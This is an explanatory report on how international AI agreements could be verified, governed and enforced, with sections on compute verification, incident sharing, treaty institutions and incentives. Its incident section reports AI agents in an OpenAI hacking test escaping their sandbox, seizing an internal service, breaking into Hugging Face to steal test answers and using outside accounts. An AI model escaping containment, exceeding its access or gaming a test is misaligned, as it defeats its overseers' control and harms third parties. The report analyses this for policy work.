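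Unlike interviews, which help only if inspectors know whom to ask, whistleblowing can reveal projects that nobody suspected. Baker and colleagues favour private, narrowly scoped channels that would let an employee report a violation to the verifier without publishing the company's secrets.

If AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people will know about any given project, so interviews and whistleblowers will reveal less. But the agents run on chips, and at a declared site their instructions and results could pass through the taps. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors inside the sealed room to screen sampled records for forbidden uses. A verifier might therefore find it easier to check the work of a thousand AI researchers than that of ten human ones, who can discuss their work without leaving a record.

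### How ready is the technology?

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how feasible each method was and how long it would take to prepare. They assumed strong political support and a well-funded government trying to cheat.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting the power to a data centre | High | Under 1 year |
| Keeping detailed records of training | High | Under 1 year |
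| Slow connections between pods of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and network readings with an approved job | High | Under 2 years |
| Adding up all the computing at a site | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Chips that are useful only for inference | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Re-running samples in a data centre both sides trust | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor or restrict AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

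The quickest methods are either blunt, like cutting the power, or incomplete, like keeping records that nobody can yet check safely. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology. If a government let inspectors read all the code on its chips, they could start almost immediately, but the government would have to reveal considerable secrets. They also doubt that methods designed today would withstand superintelligent AI that was helping someone cheat.

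In July 2025, the Oxford report similarly concluded that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort and possibly within a few years. It rated agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies as only "maybe" verifiable after five years. Even then, it saw limited prospects for regulating AI weapons, because the devices move around and armies keep them secret. Baker and colleagues think that methods involving people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

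Some of that work has begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system that combines network taps and recalculation on a rack of H200 chips. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed to hash all of a data centre's traffic has not been built, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

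Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding trial that is now under way. The start-up is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment should show where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model is loaded. The institute's own security team will then try to defeat it, using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. One target of the 18-month project is to estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of at most 10%.

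Both companies build this technology and have a stake in its future, but both report gaps in it. Lucid Computing reports that Amodo's review of the field rated physical security, the installation of taps and the security of the recalculation servers as not on track, and found that nobody had begun independent attacks on recalculation systems. Lucid adds that its own equipment is not "treaty-grade" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

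Verification technology affects how much economic disruption a treaty would cause, as well as whether states could check compliance. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let those data centres switch back on for permitted work. A government that wants to be able to pause training without closing the services its economy relies on therefore has a reason to fund the tools before deciding whether it wants a treaty.

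## What would governments tell one another?

Governments could warn one another about dangerous AI before the verification equipment is ready, and even before they agree on any limits. They might share four kinds of information, each of which would go to different recipients and carry different risks for the sender.

| Information | Who would receive it | What they gain | What the sender exposes |
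| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning of an incident | Countries in danger, then all parties | Time to protect their people and networks | Its own failure, and perhaps software flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Result of an evaluation | A technical body or a few cleared officials | Notice of what other models may soon be able to do | How advanced its models are, and which dangerous tasks they can do |
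| Safety method | Developers in every country | Fewer accidents | Techniques that may make a rival's models more useful, or help someone evade the safeguard |
| Scientific assessment | The public | Common facts for negotiations | Very little, if it relies on published research |

### How much detail is safe?

A detailed report of a dangerous capability can help its readers reproduce it. Suppose testers find that a new model can guide a non-expert through making a virus. Other governments would want to know, because other models may be able to do the same within months. But the testers' questions and the model's answers would amount to instructions. Governments could more safely report only that the model had exceeded an agreed danger level on an agreed test, and how its developer had secured it. Even then, rivals would learn that the capability is achievable, and recipients who can't see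 the details would have to take the sender's word for the result.

Two governments can compare results only if they use similar tests, so they might share testing methods first. They should keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them and make its score meaningless.

Reporting duties can discourage thorough testing, just as capability thresholds can. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) therefore proposes setting minimum requirements for companies' risk assessments and letting companies submit some reports anonymously. A government might likewise avoid looking for problems if it expected rivals to exploit what it reported.

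A government can benefit from sharing its safety methods, because an accident in a rival's laboratory could harm it too. General lessons, such as not relying on a single barrier around a dangerous test, carry little risk to share. Sharing the exact rules that a monitoring system uses to spot misbehaviour is riskier, because anyone who knew them could work around them.

Shared assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report or the work of the UN's scientific panel, are the easiest of the four for rivals to produce together, but the least timely. Published research contains little information about models that companies use only internally, which are often the most capable ones.

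### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what an incident warning would involve. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in a closed environment called a sandbox (OpenAI, 2026). AI agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

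The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The last column suggests what a treaty could have required.

| Date | What happened | Possible notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI tells its own government |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI tells its own government |
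| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None, because OpenAI had not noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent and said it had told law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible | First warning to other countries, with the origin unknown |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own test and told Hugging Face | Second notice, with the origin and the steps taken to stop the agents |
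| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | |
| 28 July | OpenAI said the agents had also used accounts on four other services | Update to the countries concerned |

A duty to warn other countries immediately would not have helped on 11 July, because a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI. But OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over the internal service, and now acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A duty to report such near misses to domestic authorities might have brought in outsiders before the attack.

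The days from 16 to 20 July matter most for relations between rivals. Investigators knew that an AI agent had attacked a major platform, but not whose agent it was. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might well have suspected a deliberate American attack. A government could have reduced that danger by telling others early that the agent's origin was unknown and asking whether they recognised it.

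In the first warning, a government would need to tell other countries which services were affected, whether the attack was continuing and which passwords to change. It could wait to explain how the attack worked until the flaw was repaired. OpenAI reported the flaws privately to the software's developer, JFrog, and its later technical report describes them in detail but leaves one affected company unnamed.

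The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face advises having such a model ready before an attack. Defenders everywhere could use this advice, and sharing it reveals no secrets.

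### Reporting at home

A government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident to anyone. California, New York and Illinois require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They think the law arguably did not apply to the OpenAI incident. It is hard to tell, partly because deciding whether a report was due would require the facts that the report would contain.

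OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, classifies the same event as a disruption of critical infrastructure. If governments used definitions that differed this much, one government could expect a warning that another saw no need to send.

European law has a similar gap. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and the model mainly responsible for the incident was never meant for release. OpenAI did file an EU report on a separate case, in which its agents took over a German wiki, but outside researchers found the problem before the company or the regulators did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

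Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security, even if no one was harmed. This rule would have covered the events of May and early July. It would also produce many more reports, so most should probably stay with national authorities, and only reports of events that could affect other countries should be shared internationally.

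A treaty would also have to address reporting deadlines and secrecy rules. California's law, in the text published by Counsel Stack, allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Counting 15 days from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, far too late to help a foreign network under attack. The law also allows only officials who need to know to see reports on companies' internal use of models, so a treaty would have to let governments send a summary abroad. The EU AI Act already allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

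### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two months after the attack, the United States proposed a warning system to China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the idea to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal. The White House announced the result late on 25 September, after the summit between Trump and Xi.

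*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the announcement's two parts. One is a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with a meeting due by November. The other is a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence". China's one-page statement confirmed both but gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

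It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would have to give the other. The channel could cover only attacks that put lives at risk, or it could cover any escape from a laboratory. The Hugging Face incident would fall under the second definition but probably not the first, although Chinese developers publish models on the platform and would have wanted to know about it.

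The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. When Bessent returned from Shenzhen, the AI result he highlighted was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, so it is unclear whether the channel is working yet. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

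### A precedent for accidents

The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 led to a treaty that settles most of the questions left open in Washington. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA. It could take effect so quickly because only three states had to consent, and they could do so just by signing.

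The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to give warning if an accident at a listed type of facility releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, but states may report other accidents voluntarily.

The state must then "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and where. It must "promptly" follow with whatever it knows that could help others limit the damage, such as the suspected cause, the size of the release and the weather forecast, and keep them updated. Each party names a contact point that is always available, and the IAEA keeps the list. A state can mark the details as confidential.

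Rivals could accept this because they have to share little that they would want to hide. A neighbour needs to know where the radioactive cloud is going, but not how the reactor works. A state can report an "assumed" cause without waiting for proof, and it can opt out of the procedures for settling disputes in court. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

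A requirement to report AI accidents would be easier to evade than one to report nuclear accidents. Radiation crosses borders and sets off other countries' detectors, so a government that hides a large nuclear accident will probably be found out. An AI agent that escapes may leave no trace that other governments can recognise, or its traces may look like ordinary hacking.

### A precedent for encounters between rivals

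In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into one another, and their crews and pilots made threatening moves at close range. The two navies agreed on rules in 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Incidents at Sea Agreement forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships and requires spy ships to keep a safe distance. Each side should normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides report incidents through naval attachés, the officers posted at each embassy, and meet every year to review them. The agreement does not limit either navy's size or weapons.

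The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement worked partly because naval officers ran it quietly. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that they negotiated it in two nine-day sessions. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Americans had a special stamp for review papers, "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", and a Soviet admiral admitted at a meeting that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules. He would probably not have said so in public. It also helped that both navies had crews at risk and could see what the other's ships did.

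The reviews continued through the tense early 1980s. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped", according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). Lehman had an interest in praising his own navy's agreement, but a book review from Air University also reports a dramatic fall in the number and severity of incidents. Better relations in the 1970s may explain some of that improvement. The agreement covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in disputed waters off Crimea.

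The U.S.-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea might work less well as a model for the United States and China. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against a similar naval agreement between them, partly because Washington and Moscow both wanted free navigation, while Washington and Beijing interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. An AI channel has a comparable problem because both governments hack foreign networks on purpose, so either might treat a report of an accidental intrusion as a cover story.

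An AI agreement could model its incident notifications on the nuclear convention and its follow-up meetings on the naval agreement. At these meetings, engineers from both countries could privately review the year's incidents and why each happened. They would need authority to admit mistakes, which company lawyers and politicians may be reluctant to give them.

### Does talk without limits change anything?

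A warning system leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. It would not have kept OpenAI's agents in their sandbox, and a government could point to the channel as proof of responsibility while refusing to accept any rules. Trump agreed to the channel but, in Shenzhen, still opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much for competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

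Supporters can reply that notification creates definitions and contacts that later limits will need. The naval agreement gives this some support. According to the Department of the Navy, the two sides negotiated a protocol at the first annual review, in 1973, that extended protection to non-military ships. They already had the people, the vocabulary and a year of cases to discuss. But the agreement never led to limits on either navy, although U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) shows that American and Russian officers were still holding the reviews that year. The precedent therefore suggests that regular contact can improve rules of conduct, but it gives much less reason to expect limits on capability.

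Incident reports could still change what governments are willing to accept. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, and OpenAI asked for a stricter version of a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A sensible first task for the dialogue between Washington and Beijing would be to agree on a list of reportable incidents. The two sides would have to define "escape" to decide whether an escape from a test belongs on the list, and they could use the same definition in a ban.

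## Who would run the agreement and update its rules?

Two navies could review their incidents through attachés and a yearly meeting, but limits on AI would need a permanent institution. It would have five jobs:

- setting standards, such as which tests a model must pass
- inspecting chip factories, data centres and laboratories
- judging whether a party has broken the rules
- changing the compute threshold as algorithms improve
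- convening governments in an emergency

Without an institution, governments have to run the agreement and update its rules among themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention works this way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that it took defectors to expose the secret Soviet bioweapons programme.

Several bodies could share the work. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, suggests a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency for standards and monitoring, a joint laboratory, and a separate mechanism for settling disputes. With that separation, the inspectors who accused a country would not also judge the case. None of these bodies exists yet. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described international proposals on compute as conceptual or in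 early negotiation.

### Four designs

| Design | Who decides | Who inspects | How fast it can act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | A board or council of member states | The institution's own staff | Inspections can be quick, but a verdict may take years |
| Certification of national regulators | An international organisation sets standards and certifies countries | Each country's regulator inspects companies, and the organisation audits the regulator | A regulator can act at once at home; pressure on a lax regulator takes longer |
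| Council led by the United States and China | The two governments, by agreement | A technical body and both governments' inspectors | Within hours if they agree, never if they don't |
| Joint international laboratory | A council of its member states | Its managers check its own work, but other inspectors must look for rival projects | It can stop its own training immediately |

The IAEA is the usual model for an inspection body. Even Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) calls its inspections of civil nuclear sites extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Penalties are much slower. After an opposition group revealed a secret Iranian enrichment site in August 2002, the IAEA's board took until September 2005 to find Iran in breach, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

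The Security Council would be poorly suited to judging AI violations, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspectors would mainly need access to the leading powers. The OPCW is a better precedent on this point, because every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention accepts the same inspection rules.

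Trager and his co-authors instead propose that an international organisation certify national regulators, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits countries' aviation authorities. ICAO publishes the results, and the US aviation regulator can bar airlines based in countries that fall short. For AI, American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, so secrets would not have to leave either country. The international organisation could also inspect companies for small states that cannot afford a regulator.

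A weakness of the scheme is that rivals would have to trust each other's officials. Hans Blix, when he headed the IAEA, compared its work to lift inspections and remarked that a notice from the building's owner might not be as credible as an inspector's. The scheme also covers only civilian AI.

Aviation has a looser rule. Jianyun Huang explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that a country may depart from an ICAO standard if it notifies the organisation. Publicity keeps most countries compliant, but the rule would not suit a compute cap, because a state that wanted to train a forbidden model would give notice and train it anyway.

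In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the US–China council that approves challenge inspections also sets overall policy, and either country can veto a decision by the technical body. The head of that body, the director-general, can change the compute threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This gives the two governments time to negotiate, though one that dislikes the change can wait for it to lapse. The director-general can also use this power to raise the threshold, but it should probably be limited to lowering it.

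A joint laboratory would do the most dangerous work itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals that would let only such a laboratory train models above a set threshold. Tolga Bilge puts the threshold at 10²³ FLOP, Miotti and Wasil at 10²⁴, and Cass-Beggs and his co-authors at the limit of "tolerable" risk. If nobody else could build these models, companies would have less reason to race. But the parties would still need inspectors to find secret projects, and scientists from every member country could take the laboratory's methods home.

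The closest precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, several of which discuss the plan. The United States proposed that an international organisation control fissionable raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. China would probably be suspicious of a joint AI laboratory in California for the same reason. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows that many governments can jointly fund and direct research, but nothing CERN makes would let one member dominate the others.

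### One proposal under three voting rules

Suppose an agreement has 100 parties, including the United States and China, and a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The technical body proposes halving the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Parties in favour | Consensus | Two-thirds vote | US–China council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All except one small state | Blocked | Passes, 99 to 1 | Passes |
| All except China | Blocked | Passes, 99 to 1 | Blocked |
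| All except the United States and China | Blocked | Passes, 98 to 2 | Blocked |
| The United States, China and 58 others | Blocked | Fails, 60 to 40 | Passes |

Consensus means that no party formally objects, so a state with doubts can stay silent. But the small state in the top row might be indifferent to the threshold and holding out for money or a concession in another negotiation.

A two-thirds vote removes that power. It also lets a majority impose a limit on the two countries where most frontier developers are based, and both might then leave. The council avoids this risk, but 98 parties have no vote on a rule that binds them.

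The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires certain decisions to have the support of two thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI agreement could similarly require two thirds overall and a majority of the states with frontier developers. If there were five such states, a decision could pass over the objections of one or two of them, but if there were only two, both would have to agree, so each would have a veto.

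Under all three rules, a failed vote leaves the old threshold in place, so anyone who prefers a weaker limit benefits from deadlock unless the treaty already schedules the threshold to fall.

### Keeping the numbers current

If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, halving the threshold offsets less than five months of progress. An institution that needed a year for each halving would fall further behind each year.

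Ordinary amendments are too slow to keep up with gains in AI training efficiency. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali in October 2016 to cut HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, and the amendment entered into force in January 2019. China accepted it only in 2021 and the United States in 2022. At a sixfold annual rate, training would have become about fifty times as efficient in the 27 months between the agreement and its entry into force.

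Negotiators can make rules faster to update by putting technical details in an annex that the parties can change by a simpler procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with its lists of chemicals. If the executive council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the full conference of parties decides. No country has to ratify the result. Adding the Novichok nerve agents still took about twenty months, from a proposal in October 2018 to June 2020. At the sixfold annual rate, AI would become twenty times more efficient in that time.

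The Montreal Protocol has its own shortcut, called an adjustment, which lets the parties change how much of a listed chemical countries may produce or consume, and by when. If they can't reach consensus, they can use the double majority described above. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the treaty's custodian circulates it. In 2007, the parties used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, another group of refrigerants, by ten years. HFCs required an amendment because an adjustment can't add a new chemical to the treaty.

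An AI treaty could distinguish adjustments from amendments, as the Montreal Protocol does. The parties would use an adjustment to lower a compute threshold or the size at which a cluster must be registered, but a new kind of duty, such as a limit on inference, would need an amendment that each state ratifies. The Montreal timetable would still be too slow. States must receive a proposal six months before the meeting that decides on it, and an adjustment takes effect six months afterwards, so the process takes at least a year.

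Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review the threshold at least once a year. Other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues think reviews might be necessary every couple of months, but a conference of 100 governments is unlikely to manage that. The parties could instead set limits in advance and let the technical body act within them. For example, the body could be allowed to halve the threshold up to once a quarter, which would keep up with a sixteenfold annual gain. Larger changes would go to a vote.

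National legislatures may reasonably object that they would be ratifying rules nobody has written yet, and courts may share this concern. In 2006, a US appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. Those decisions were not adjustments, but the case shows why a country should pass a domestic law that gives later changes legal effect.

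### Who could raise the limit again?

Somebody must also decide when AI has become safe enough to relax the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that listed conditions for ending the treaty altogether, so negotiators would have little to copy.

One option is a council of safety experts. It could estimate the chance of human extinction with and without the limit, but governments might weigh that danger against unemployment differently, and would be reluctant to let the experts decide. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of safety problems. Companies would then have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of the list, whether or not they had made AI safe.

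A fixed expiry date is much easier to verify. But if developers expected the agreement to lapse, they could spend the final year preparing for a burst of training. Finke recommends combining the approaches by keeping the limit in place for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for developing AI safely.

### Should every country have a vote?

AI will affect jobs, schools and hospitals even in states without frontier developers, so they have a stake in the rules. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, warn that many of these states will "simply import rules, tools, and dependencies designed elsewhere". Both were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, and they want a globally representative agency. Huang favours an intergovernmental organisation partly because equal votes in its main assembly would give developing countries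 leverage.

Some of these states also have factories that the leading powers depend on, such as those making chip-printing machines in the Netherlands and memory chips in South Korea. Their governments could reasonably ask for a say before letting inspectors into those factories. Taiwan is harder to accommodate because most countries do not recognise it as a state. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

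The case for a small group rests partly on speed and secrecy. Two governments can agree on a new threshold in an afternoon. A body that sets thresholds also has to know how efficient the best algorithms are, and every additional government could leak that information. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets. They add that powerful states may not join unless they have extra influence.

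Chesterman and Hall would start without the United States and China if necessary, so that the two cannot hold the process "hostage". This could work for the agency they describe, which would collect evidence, support common testing standards and help governments build expertise, but would not license every model. A compute cap, though, would need both countries from the start.

The IAEA offers a partial compromise. Its outgoing board reserves seats on the next board for the ten members then most advanced in nuclear technology, and other members fill the remaining seats. With a similar rule for AI, a country that caught up would gain a seat without a change to the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the council to add members and to invite other parties to its debates, but invited parties could not vote.

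### Could the regulator itself become dangerous?

The power to inspect any data centre and stop any large training run could be abused. A government might use the monitoring to track dissident researchers, an inspector might steal a company's methods, or council members could hold back competitors. Under the MIRI draft, a French laboratory that wanted to train a model above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, whose countries have competing companies. The veto would protect the United States and China from each other, but it would not protect France if the two agreed.

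Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, but they argue that the current path is worse because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. This argument is stronger if superintelligence is near. A flawed regulator may well be the smaller danger if superintelligence is a few years away, but if it is many decades away, people would live under the regulator's powers for decades before the threat was imminent.

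The proposed safeguards limit what any one person or government can do:

- **Limits on office:** the director-general in the MIRI draft serves four years, renewable once, and the council can recall them. Trager and colleagues suggest elected staff with limited terms and regional quotas.
- **Limits on information:** inspectors could examine training data only under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and could not take storage devices away. The IAEA protects intelligence that governments share with it through non-disclosure agreements and by showing it to only a few staff.
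- **Limits on scope:** a narrow mandate would let inspectors check compute and chips but not, say, read customers' conversations for a police force.

None of these would help the French laboratory much, because it would need written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal to judges whom neither Washington nor Beijing could dismiss. The dispute mechanism that Cass-Beggs and his co-authors suggest could hear such appeals, but a two-member council would have little reason to create a court that could overrule it.

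The final safeguard is the right to leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, to let parties respond if an outsider starts to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A shorter period would better protect a state from an abusive regulator, but would give the other parties less time to prepare for that state's return to unrestricted development.

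## Why would states join and keep to it?

States can leave a treaty or stay in and cheat, so it lasts only while its most important parties prefer complying to either option. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that rivals can manage this problem without trusting each other. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and would settle for making cheating so risky and expensive that a self-interested government complies.

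### The arithmetic of cheating

Suppose a government would gain G from cheating undetected, would lose L if others caught it, and thinks they would catch it with probability p. Cheating pays when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

or, rearranged, when p is below G / (G + L). With G = 100 and L = 300, the break-even point is 25%. If the chance of detection is 20%, the government expects to gain 0.8 × 100 = 80 and lose 0.2 × 300 = 60, so it cheats. If the chance is 40%, it expects to gain 60 and lose 120, so it complies.

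A lead in AI might be worth far more than that. An essay in Lawfare on the race between the United States and China describes the hope that winning will bring "absolute, unassailable military dominance" and the fear that second place could mean annihilation. The table shows how the break-even point moves if a government believes this, and if it also thinks the forbidden project could end in a catastrophe, counted as a loss of 100,000 in arbitrary units.

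| What the government expects from cheating | G | L | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A commercial advantage | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| A decisive lead | 10,000 | 300 | 97% |
| A decisive lead, with ten times the penalty | 10,000 | 3,000 | 77% |
| A decisive lead and a 5% risk of catastrophe | 5,000 | 300 | 94% |
| A decisive lead and a 10% risk of catastrophe | 0 | 300 | None |

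Even if the penalty were ten times as large, inspectors would need a 77% chance of catching the project to deter cheating, which they would struggle to guarantee for a small hidden site. A strong enough fear of catastrophe can do more. A government that puts the risk at 5% needs almost as much monitoring as one that sees no risk, but at 10% it has no reason to cheat even without monitoring. Good evidence about the danger might therefore do more for compliance than extra inspectors.

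The formula is too simple for AI in some ways. G should include only the risk that cheating adds, so a government that expects its rival to build the same system anyway will subtract little for catastrophe. If inspectors discover a project after it has produced a decisive lead, the other parties may no longer be able to impose any penalty. G also depends on keeping the lead. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a country racing at full speed would soon lose its methods to spies and hackers, and its rival would catch up. A government that believed this would expect to gain much less from cheating.

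### What could the parties offer?

Simsek and a co-author at the University of Hamburg think most research on why states obey international law concentrates on punishment and has neglected rewards. For AI, the obvious rewards are chips, access to models and a share of the profits or scientific results. A post by MIRI suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Richer parties would also give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their monitoring costs, which are large for a small economy.

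The form of the reward affects whether a state keeps to the rules after it joins. A country that has received a shipment of chips still has them after it breaks the agreement, and nobody can take back a copy of a model's weights. But if a country rents chips in a data centre in another party's territory, the owner can cut it off the same day. That possible loss of access adds to L. Renting also makes the country dependent, and a government that has seen powerful states use supplies as leverage may want a guarantee that an unrelated dispute over fishing or steel won't end its access.

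The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best-known bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and admit inspectors. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that more than 190 countries have signed and that only North Korea has withdrawn.

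Many of those countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the agreement. More than fifty years after the treaty entered into force, all five still have nuclear arsenals. India never joined and built nuclear weapons, yet in 2008 it received an exemption that let it buy civil nuclear technology. Members without nuclear weapons had accepted inspections of all their nuclear material to get the same trade.

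An AI agreement would invite the same complaint if it let the leading countries keep their best models while all others gave up building them. A promise to "negotiate in good faith" has no date or quantity, so it is hard to show that a government has broken it. The leading countries could instead commit to giving the others a fixed number of chip-hours a year. If they failed to deliver, the others would automatically be released from some duty.

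Security assurances are harder to make believable. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A state that gave up frontier AI would want protection from rivals' AI-assisted cyberattacks. After Ukraine's experience, it might reasonably prefer help repairing its networks to a signed promise.

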